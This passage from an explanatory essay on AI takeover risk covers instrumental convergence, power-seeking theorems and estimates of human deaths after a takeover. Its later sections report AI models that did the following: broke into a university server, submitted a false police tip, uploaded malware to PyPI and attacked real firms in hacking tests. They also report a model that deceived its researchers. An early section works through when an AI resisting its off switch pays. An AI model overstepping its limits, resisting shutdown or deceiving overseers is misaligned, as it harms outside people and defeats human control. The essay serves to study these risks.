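Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people with very different aims in life fill in their tax returns without having an urge to do so.

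Bostrom thought that a superintelligent system could seek almost unlimited resources. A single self-replicating space probe could start colonising much of the universe, so collecting more resources would be worthwhile even if each addition was worth little. A system whose goals concerned only the Earth could still use distant matter to build defences around it.

But he also gave exceptions. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as some copy with the same goals survives. A system that can't get resources easily, or that faces rivals as strong as itself, may do better to leave those resources alone. The argument for survival also applies only to systems with goals that extend into the future, so a system whose only goal is to win today's chess game gains nothing from being switched on tomorrow.

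### Resources, the off switch and rivals

People could get in a superintelligence's way by using resources that would serve its goal, by switching it off or changing it, or by building a rival.

The crop system that clears villages for their soil is an example of a conflict over resources. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that any superintelligence indifferent to people would end up in such a conflict. Plants, animals and people contain energy that it could use. The Sun contains far more, but a system doesn't have to choose between them. It would take both, as long as living things yield more energy than it costs to collect. It could also kill everyone without touching them, by enclosing the Sun to capture its light and leaving the Earth to freeze. (How much a system would lose by sparing people is a separate question.)

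The off switch matters more to some systems than to others. Suppose that people will switch a system off with probability *s* if it cooperates. If it resists, it succeeds with probability *r*, and if it fails they certainly switch it off. Cooperating leaves it running with probability 1 − *s*, so a system that cares only about continuing its work should resist if

*r* > 1 − *s*.

If a system has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off, resisting is worthwhile only if it would work more than 90 per cent of the time. Once people have decided to switch the system off, any chance of success is enough. A weak system with a bad objective would therefore usually cooperate, and might stop cooperating once it became strong enough to resist successfully.

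The third obstacle is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Soares concedes that humanity alone might be no match for a superintelligence, but argues that a second superintelligence could threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring all of them forever as they tried to evade it. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could assign several equally intelligent guards to each person, and that running the guards would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. If so, the threat of a rival is a reason to take control from people but not to kill them, though permanent loss of control would still be a catastrophe.

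Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described a related danger in a September 2026 interview (reported in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He imagined an AI that has to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton thought more intelligence might make people safer if the AI's main concern was their well-being. In his view, though, the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal they are given.

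He also expected a much more intelligent AI to take control often, simply "because that's the way to get stuff done", just as a parent in a hurry ties a child's shoelaces. The AI wouldn't have to be hostile or afraid of being switched off to do this.

The danger of wrong goals is one step in a longer argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. MIRI concludes that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The three obstacles help explain why wrong goals would be lethal, but not why we should expect a superintelligence to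 have them.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simple example of their reasoning, a system can either let people switch it off, which ends the episode, or stay on and then choose one of three permanent end states: growing wheat, rice or maize. It knows where each action leads and always picks the end state it ranks highest.

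There are 24 ways to rank the four end states. Being switched off ranks first in six of them, and one of the crops ranks first in the other 18. If every ranking is equally likely, the system has a three in four chance of staying on.

You can get the same result by swapping outcomes within a ranking. If a ranking puts being switched off first, swapping that outcome with wheat gives a ranking that favours staying on. Swapping it with rice or maize does the same, so every ranking that favours being switched off corresponds to three that favour staying on. With 99 crops instead of three, the system would stay on 99 times in 100.

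Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power that a system has in a state *s* as

power = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)).

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state now, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the system can collect from there on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. The average covers all the reward functions the system might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the system can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

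Suppose the reward for each end state is a random number between 0 and 1. A system that is switched off can reach only one end state, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. A system that can still choose among the three crops gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4.

The general theorems cover much larger environments, provided that one set of options contains a copy of the other with the states relabelled. The larger set is then at least as likely to contain the best choice, counting all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. In Pac-Man, for instance, the player can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and reach thousands of other final positions. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, the best long-run policy avoids the ghost.

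The theorems assume that a system is optimal, meaning it never makes a mistake, and that it can see the whole state of its environment. Trained systems meet neither condition. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough. It is roughly that changing a system's settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from the small set of outcomes to the larger one in several ways. In the crop example, a system that picks an end state at random also stays on three times in four. A system that always chooses the off switch, whatever its settings, does not meet this condition. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful training methods will be easier to redirect, because people want AI that can take on many different tasks.

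This extension still makes the other large assumption, that every way of assigning the rewards counts equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they trained systems to accept being switched off and succeeded nine times in ten, only one system in ten would resist, however many crops there were to grow. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The system in the crop example harms nobody by staying on, and they say they don't yet understand formally when a system that seeks power takes it away from others.

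### How much power would a system seek?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this establishes a danger of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from a well-known version of the argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which predicts that by 2070:

- It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
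- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
- Some agents with wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad challenges the idea that instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people would seek permanent control over humanity. For the argument to work, many intelligent agents must be likely to pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Showing that power would help an AI,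 or even that the AI would pursue some power, isn't enough.

An AI with a slightly wrong goal, such as one that valued green tea a little too highly, would be misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad describes two faults that would be serious enough to make a system treat people as obstacles. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. An AI managing crops would have this fault if it counted the end of human self-government as no worse than losing a million tonnes of grain. In rapid swamping, an agent values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. The crop AI might count disempowerment as equal to losing a trillion tonnes, and still disempower people because it expected to gain two trillion.

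Thorstad sees little evidence that training will produce either fault. The standard examples of AI learning the wrong goal come from simple systems. One, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Language models understand much more. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave moral reasons.

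The bank robbery comparison is a good answer to anyone who goes straight from "power is useful" to "AI will take over". It doesn't show that a system indifferent to people would be safe, because giving people no weight at all is the extreme case of catastrophic underweighting. The disagreement is about how likely training is to produce such a system. GPT-4o's refusal is only weak evidence on that, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish. (Experiments have tested how models act.)

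Thorstad has three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that it mainly supports the claim that an AI would resist being switched off, not that it would set out to disempower humanity. A system that seeks power in their sense tries to be in a good position to achieve its goals, and its goal could be to save the whales.

He then asks what would happen if designers replaced the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that a system can enter but never leave. In the crop example, suppose Dreamland contains 97 end states, in each of which the system counts a different number of sheep. That makes 100 end states in total, and if all rankings of them are equally likely, 97 per cent favour Dreamland. If real systems behaved like this, people could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland. But if they would see that one sheep-counting state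 is much like another, we can learn little about what they will do by counting states.

The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and the number of ways to rearrange them doesn't show that it could easily have had different ones. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these acts would make him prefer robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but none of this makes him more likely to have become a criminal.

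These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast. They affect Omohundro's argument less because it doesn't depend on counting. No wheat grows in Dreamland, so a system that cares about wheat has as much reason to stay out as to avoid being switched off. Whether such a system would go further and disempower people depends on what else it values and what it could get away with.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to examine what agents with randomly selected desires would do. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that such agents may tend to keep their options open, but argued that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

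In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replied to both critics and found some truth on each side. He proved that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. But real choices rarely take this form, because most open some possibilities and close others.

He also proved that no general ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others with a sixth each. An agent that finds three outcomes excellent and one terrible prefers A, because A guarantees an excellent outcome and B leaves a one in six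 chance of the terrible one. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers B, because B gives it a half chance of that outcome instead of a third.

The difficulty disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent in Tarsney's model would prefer another position to it. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict well if an AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, unless the AI already has very good prospects without that power or would lose a lot by seeking it. He thinks the argument may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful agents, where grabbing power is risky and nobody can get close to controlling everything.

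### Trade, avoidance and indifference

Agents with conflicting goals often coexist without destroying each other. Sometimes they trade. People could wipe out bees but protect them instead, because bees pollinate crops. Sometimes they avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, or as rival companies do when each finds it cheaper to look for new customers than to ruin the other. Often one side ignores the other, as most people ignore plankton. A superintelligence might treat people in any of these ways. Greater ability would make it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or find resources elsewhere, so ability alone doesn't determine which it would do.

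The usual reply is that such settlements require both sides to have roughly equal power. Companies avoid price wars because their rivals can hurt them. People could do little harm to a superintelligence, which might think far faster than they do. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.

Parity isn't always necessary, as the bees show, but without it the weaker party needs something that the stronger party can't easily replace. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented. Most of the remaining horses are there because some people like them. He expects that a capable enough AI could turn the matter in our bodies into a better trading partner than we are. Bostrom made a similar point about systems that cooperate only as a means to another goal: a system that computes digits of pi would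 work with people only until it expected that destroying them would get it more digits.

The strong may ignore the weak, but this protects the weak only while the strong have no use for the place where they live. People who clear rainforest for pasture kill the beetles there without any hostility toward them.

The case for parity is weaker when people are not a serious threat. A superintelligence that people can't hurt has less reason to start a fight, even though it would also risk less in one. Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Soares's post that killing most people to win a conflict is more plausible for weaker AI systems, which might have no other way to make sure people were harmless.

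Competition between AI systems of similar power could also endanger people. Christiano thought that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely reason would be a conflict between powerful AI systems. Developing a few days faster makes almost no difference to the total resources AI systems can eventually collect, but it could decide which of two rivals wins. To get ahead, either rival might take resources that people need.

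## Would a system indifferent to people kill them or leave them alive?

An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them, would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived. Whether people would also die depends on how much the AI cares about them. The main participants in this debate mostly expect a completely indifferent AI to kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth, but they disagree about whether an AI that cares about people very slightly would also kill them.

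### What unlimited industry would do to the Earth

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins. So if industry adds waste heat *W* to the sunlight *S* that the Earth absorbs, the Earth's temperature rises by a factor of roughly the fourth root of (1 + *W* / *S*).

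The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If an AI's industry used 6,000 times as much energy as people do now, its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight. Ignoring changes in clouds and water vapour, this would raise the average surface temperature from 15°C to about 69°C. An industry that started at people's current energy use and doubled it every year would reach that level in under 13 years. The AI might even boil the oceans on purpose to cool its computers, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

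The AI could also burn plants and animals for fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. Even if the whole planet were that rich in life, burning it all would release less energy than the Sun puts out in a thousandth of a second. The fuel would matter only to an AI that hadn't yet built much in space.

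If the AI later enclosed the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm), the Earth might cook in the collectors' infrared radiation rather than freeze, as *If Anyone Builds It* adds. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight is possible but takes effort, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth and would keep drifting into the gap. Christiano thinks that climate damage from rapid industrial growth, which would also come sooner, is a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere.

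Some people doubt that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs would not kill or rob people because this would undermine a property system that the AIs themselves found extremely valuable. His argument is more convincing while many parties share power than after a takeover, when AIs might be able to keep a property system that covered only themselves.

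### A billionth of everything

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano replied to Soares that an AI that spared people would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly because of delay. An AI that develops as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

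A month's delay would lose the AI very little compared with what it could gain in the long run. As the universe expands, galaxies move permanently out of reach. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could still reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light years away, measured in today's distances, and that limit shrinks by about one light year per year. When a sphere's radius shrinks by a small fraction, its volume shrinks by about three times that fraction, so a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16 billion, or one part in five billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

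An AI willing to give up even a ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive would therefore accept the delay. But an equally small preference for people to be gone would be enough for it to kill them. Christiano concludes that such preferences matter much more than the resources an AI could gain by killing everyone.

He thinks a slight preference for people's survival is quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods they doubt exist. An AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and they would form while it was dealing with the civilisation that built it, so he sees no good reason to be confident that none would favour people. He still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent. Besides conflict, he worries that an AI might have preferences incompatible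 with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth specifically into a data centre.

### Cheap is not the same as free

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth's light would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't give you $77 just because he can afford it.

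People might not be able to buy the sunlight they need from the AI, either. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes both sides continue to exist. If an AI could grow 1,000 tonnes of grain with the sunlight that supports one farmer, and the farmer could grow only one tonne with it, the farmer couldn't grow enough to pay for the sunlight.

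Commenters noted that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that people asking an AI to let them keep what they already have are making a more sympathetic request than a stranger asking for money. The comparison supports only the claim that being able to do something easily isn't a reason to do it. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so easily. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The comparison doesn't address Christiano's claim that an AI might well have a weak preference for keeping people alive.

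Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts once it reflects on its own values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he doesn't count as sparing us. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but would remove the suffering of wild animals if they could.

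*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same supplement, describes several ways in which an AI's slight concern for people could go wrong. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. Another might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts.

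The examples show that a vague preference about people could be satisfied without doing them any good. They are less convincing for an AI that cares what existing people want, since those people would object to being replaced. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks what humanity would do if it met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet instead of being turned into computers. He thinks people would probably leave them alone, and that an AI could plausibly have the same attitude. Another commenter answers that this attitude is a very narrow target, and that humans are only one example of a mind with it.

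### What could defeat slight concern?

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025) gives three reasons why even an AI with a real but tiny wish to keep people alive might not act on it.

The AI might be impatient. If it values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.08 per cent of everything it wants through a month's delay, which is more than 800,000 times as much as a billionth. But an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover, which takes time, and more reason to accept a deal with people.

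A race between AIs could also put any AI that paused to protect people at a disadvantage. If two equally matched rivals double their factories every month and one pauses for a month, it ends up with half as many factories as the other. They could agree to pause together, so this danger depends on their failing to coordinate.

The last possibility is that the AI never gets round to keeping people alive. Human organisations rarely do a good job of tiny tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, because organising them takes more effort than the organisations think they are worth. Greenblatt considers this unlikely for an AI already running an enormous industrial expansion, but doesn't rule it out.

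A commenter on the same post raised a more basic objection, that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you just buy peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of your fruit money on apples.

Suppose that an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would lose one of them, with 100 billion stars, by sparing people. If it values each living person at a thousandth of a star, eight billion people are worth eight million stars to it, so it lets them die to gain the galaxy. If it is willing to give up as much as a billionth of what it has to keep people alive, it spares them. The first AI also cares about people, but its concern doesn't change what it does because the universe is so big.

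Greenblatt replied that he means the second kind of concern. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep people in particular, but he thinks human preferences often aren't like that. Even people who judge actions mostly by their total results probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This makes the second kind of concern believable, but no one has faced that choice, and developers may train AIs to pursue results more single-mindedly than people do.

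### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt tried to quantify this in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes". He assumes that an AI takeover has happened and counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes everyone's death within 300 years. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent, but not if they willingly become uploads, which are working copies of their brains in a computer.

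He starts with industrial expansion. He guesses that there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, whether because they care or because somebody pays them to. He puts the chance that such a motivation isn't enough at 20 per cent. The chance that it exists and is enough is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70 per cent. He also guesses that there is a 30 per cent chance of much stronger motivation, which would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15. That gives 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

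The average share of people who die is somewhat higher, at about 30 per cent. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that, cases where most but not all people die for about 7, and cases with fewer deaths for about another 7.

Some AIs might want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. People feature heavily in training data, so an AI could develop a strange preference about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

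The takeover itself could also kill many people, and an AI's slight concern for them would do little to prevent it. If killing most of humanity raised an AI's chance of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain, which is ten million times more than a billionth. Weaker AIs would have more reason to kill, and failed takeovers could be deadly too. But an AI might need human allies for a while, or might gain power so gradually that killing people would only provoke resistance. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the fact that human coups usually kill a small share of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders generally want people to rule over, while an AI would not need them.

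| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including extinction |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, including extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, or about 22 per cent if the causes are independent and can overlap. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected share of humanity that dies is

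0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half. He doesn't derive the 35 per cent step by step, but his other figures lead to much the same number. If humanity survives, industrial expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average, the takeover about 21 per cent and deliberate killing perhaps 3 per cent. If these are independent, about 36 per cent die.

Every probability in the calculation is a guess. A physical argument supports the claim that sparing people would take few resources, but nothing comparable supports the 85 per cent chance that AIs would be motivated to spare them, and the result depends heavily on that figure. One commenter on Redwood Research's site could not put the chance that AIs would care even a little above 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, with a 20 per cent chance that the motivation isn't enough, slight concern would save people from industrial expansion in only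 12 per cent of cases.

Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something equally bad to them, to about 35 per cent, and the chance that it effectively causes extinction to about 25 per cent. If his other figures stay the same, the total chance of extinction rises to about a third. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they don't rule out survival but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

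Survival might also be grim. Greenblatt says an AI with very slight concern for people could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in shelters. It could build factories at full speed until it was able to make the shelters, then pause to move everyone inside, which he thinks would probably take less than a month. Also preserving the Earth would probably delay the AI by less than a year. He expects this to take less than a billionth of its resources too, but an AI that cared only whether people were alive would have no reason to do it. Keeping people as uploads might take only about a trillionth of its resources.

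Greenblatt doesn't think moderate changes to these numbers should affect what people do now. He writes that people would still lose their power, and the future would probably be much worse, whether a takeover killed 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent.

### Payment from distant civilisations

Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on the possibility that somebody else would offer the AI something in exchange for sparing people. In later comments he gave only a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them a reason to, provided that the AIs care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original 85. But he agreed that they are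 linked, since both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds.

The buyers could be aliens the AI expects to meet or civilisations it will never meet. In the second case, which researchers call acausal trade, each side does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same, although no message or payment passes between them.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a version that uses simulations. If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, it could later simulate many worlds in which an AI has just taken over. It would give ten real planets to any simulated AI that left people alone. An AI that takes over the real Earth couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it thinks that the chance is *p*, and sparing people costs it one planet in reality, it should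 spare them when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent.

Soares objects that successful civilisations might be too rare to offer enough in exchange. In one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every chance event splits the world into branches, so humanity may keep control of AI in some of them. But if that took 75 lucky coin-flips from today, those branches would make up only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total, and everything they owned would hardly buy back a single star. Matolcsi replies that the branches could have split off 200 years ago, when humanity's chances might have been better. Nobody knows how to estimate the chances from either date, and the plan also depends on someone in the successful branches keeping the promise.

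A buyer might also want brain scans rather than living people. An AI could scan everyone's brain and store the scans until it found out who the buyers were. It could then sell to those who were only curious about humans as well as to those who wanted to help them. Greenblatt expects somebody would care enough to have the scans run, since running them would take almost no resources. He agrees that people whose scans were never run would be dead.

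## Do present AI systems push past people and rules to reach a goal?

Present AI systems sometimes break rules, and occasionally harm people, to finish a task. Nothing they have done comes close to a catastrophe, and the task was nearly always one a person had asked for. But these systems' behaviour is the only direct evidence of what AI does when a person or a rule stands in its way.

To tell a capability error from an objective error, researchers can correct the information a system is using and check whether its behavior changes. If a crop system is about to release a harmful microbe because it misread a soil test, giving it the right figures should make it stop. If it already predicts that the microbe will kill people but gives those deaths no weight, correcting its information should not stop it. With an AI model, researchers can return to an earlier point in a run, change the model's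 input and let it continue. Without this test, it can be hard to tell which kind of error occurred.

### Working around restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models doing things they should not have done on outside websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says most of these cases are forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

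Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives several examples of AI systems pushing past rules to reach a goal. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis. When it couldn't reach the tool, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5, working on a researcher's statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

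The university case looks like an error in the model's objective, because breaking into a server is a deliberate act. The model gave a lot of weight to finishing the analysis and too little to whose server it was using. The database case is less clear, because the model got access through a public dashboard and may have thought it was free to use anything it found there.

The false police tip is even harder to classify. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page with a tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site contained no description, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting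 anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The message fits two explanations. Claude may not have realised that real detectives might read the tip, which would be a capability error. Or it may have realised this but had no reason in the task to care, which would be a small case of harm through indifference.

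The tip did little damage because the police website had marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though the company's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A system that carried out one such task a minute would have done more than 100,000 others before anyone noticed the first. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring catches behaviour like this.

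### Break-ins during security tests

More serious incidents happened while Anthropic was testing how well its models could hack. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a human error in setting up the environment gave it access. In seven runs, grouped into four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems.

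In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as close to a capability error, saying the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, which had relied too much on what the models said they believed. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

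The three models studied in depth differed considerably. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that capability error played a large part, although a system that cared enough about the company would have checked first.

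An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped attacking. This also looks like a capability error, but the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the incident, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real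 was unambiguous.

This looks mainly like an error in the model's objective, though the objective didn't leave people out entirely. A system that thinks a target is equally likely to be real or simulated, and attacks anyway, treats damage to a real company as no worse than failing the exercise. Nobody knows how likely Mythos 5 thought the target was to be real. But other copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the history of the task were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. So the goal of finishing the task seems to have contributed to the mistake, and a model that reasoned better but had the same priorities might only find more convincing reasons to continue.

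### How often does this happen?

Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as severe as these four. Only 9.2 million of the records, about 2 per cent, showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. Far fewer would have given a model both a reason and an opportunity to attack something real, so a failure rate based on all 481 million would be misleadingly low.

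Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a similar exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. This time the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and the rate was much higher. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

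To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. In every such case, the newer models had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure might overstate how often they would cause real harm.

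All these models were running without the safeguards that normally block hacking, and somebody had told them to hack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents drawn from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Twenty-one of the 24 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from OpenAI. A company that publishes more incidents will have more in the list, so these numbers don't show that Anthropic's models behave worse.

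### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed the model fell short on safety. Gangwar (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

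The public description is too general to show what went wrong. Deliberate deception would point to an error in the model's objective, but a model can also make a false report because it is mistaken about what it has done, or fail to follow instructions because it misunderstood them. The six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour that OpenAI disclosed that month, mentioned in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), are also described too generally to tell. The cancellation shows that testing can catch a bad model before release, and that a company will sometimes act on the result.

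### The blackmail experiments

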